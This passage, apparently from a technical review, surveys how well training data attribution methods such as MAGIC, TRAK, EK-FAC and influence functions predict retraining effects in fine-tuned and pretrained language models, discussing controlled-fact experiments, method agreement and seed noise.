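MAGIC has passed a deletion test at this size too. Quirke and colleagues tuned a seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA, mostly on biosecurity texts, and used MAGIC to score individual tokens. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. This is convincing evidence that the scores are informative, although the test used only one combined query and compared MAGIC only with random removal.

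### Ground truth from controlled data

Another way to avoid mass retraining is to teach a model invented facts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-4B facts such as the constant output of a made-up function, which the model could have learned only from the documents about that function.

TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when one document taught each fact, but it found fewer than 10% of the right documents when 50 taught each fact. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. These drops only partly reflect a failure of the methods, because removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact should have little effect.

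The token-level loss explains part of the problem. As in a classifier, its gradient includes the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. An answer token that the fine-tuned model predicts confidently therefore contributes very little to the gradient, even though it may be the main thing the model learned from the document.

Yu and colleagues dropped the factor $1-p$ and averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the average share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

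Dropping the factor also helped when they deleted the top-ranked texts from a public fact-tracing dataset and retrained. For TRAK, the resulting fall in accuracy grew from 8% to 40%. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the fall from 30% to 46%. Unmodified TRAK did much worse here than in a similar experiment by Park and colleagues, where the fall was 34%, so some of TRAK's gain may be due to a weak starting point.

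Controlled data can also provide ground truth for pretraining. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the texts containing a chosen fact or grammatical pattern. The examples ranked highest by influence methods were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern.

In a 2026 study, Dai and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of grammatical rules. They found that removing influential sentences that did not match a rule's filter lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

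### Why agreement is not accuracy

Comparing methods with one another requires no retraining. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each tuned with LoRA on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal vectors, vectors from separate embedding models, or word overlap. For each combination of model and dataset, they scored 1,000 random documents and correlated the methods' rankings.

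Methods based on the same kind of information agreed moderately overall, but methods based on different kinds agreed little, and the correlation between gradient methods and embedding similarity was negligible. The pattern was similar across models, but the correlations were considerably lower than an earlier study had found for BERT.

Schoenegger and Roth don't use agreement to judge quality, because two methods can agree perfectly when both are poor and disagree almost completely when both are useful. For example, suppose two methods each have a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects. Their correlation with each other is 1 if they make identical errors, but only $0.4^2=0.16$ if their errors are independent, and it could be as low as −0.68.

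Schoenegger and Roth also measure how often one method's scores predict which of two random documents another method ranks higher. Gradient similarity and influence functions did well on this measure despite their negligible rank correlation. The researchers take this as a sign that one method could still replace the other for some purposes.

However, their test fits the direction of the relationship separately for each query, so a method that exactly reverses another's ranking would score 100%. Apart from sampling error, the accuracy for one query is $(1+|\tau|)/2$, where $\tau$ is the Kendall correlation between the rankings, so an accuracy of 75% needs a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5. If accuracy is high but the average correlation is near zero, the rankings most likely agree on some queries and run in opposite directions on others, which would make the method a poor substitute.

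### Which classifier findings carry over?

Several findings also hold for generative models. Last-layer similarity predicts the results of retraining poorly. Heavy compression reduces accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' test, LoGRA scored 0.14 with 1,152 numbers per example and 0.18 with 18,432. DataInf gives nearly the same results as the gradient dot product, as the task results for Llama-3.2-1B show.

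Averaging over models probably also helps. EK-FAC scored 0.257 with a single GPT-2 checkpoint, and Vary and colleagues measured 0.464 with ten models on a similar task. However, the two tests also treated seeds differently.

SOURCE still outperformed influence functions on GPT-2, but not on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The very low seed noise of BERT on QNLI did not recur. GPT-2's noise-to-signal ratio was twice BERT's, even though GPT-2 has one less source of randomness because it needs no new classification head.

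Attribution scores may also predict the results of retraining less accurately for larger models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting a large language model's training data.

The biggest gap is that none of these experiments measures seed noise in a model larger than GPT-2. Sun and colleagues used one run per subset, and Liu and colleagues used one seed per model, so neither experiment can show how much of a large model's response to its training data would persist with a different seed. None of the experiments compares attribution accuracy between LoRA and full fine-tuning of the same model, either.
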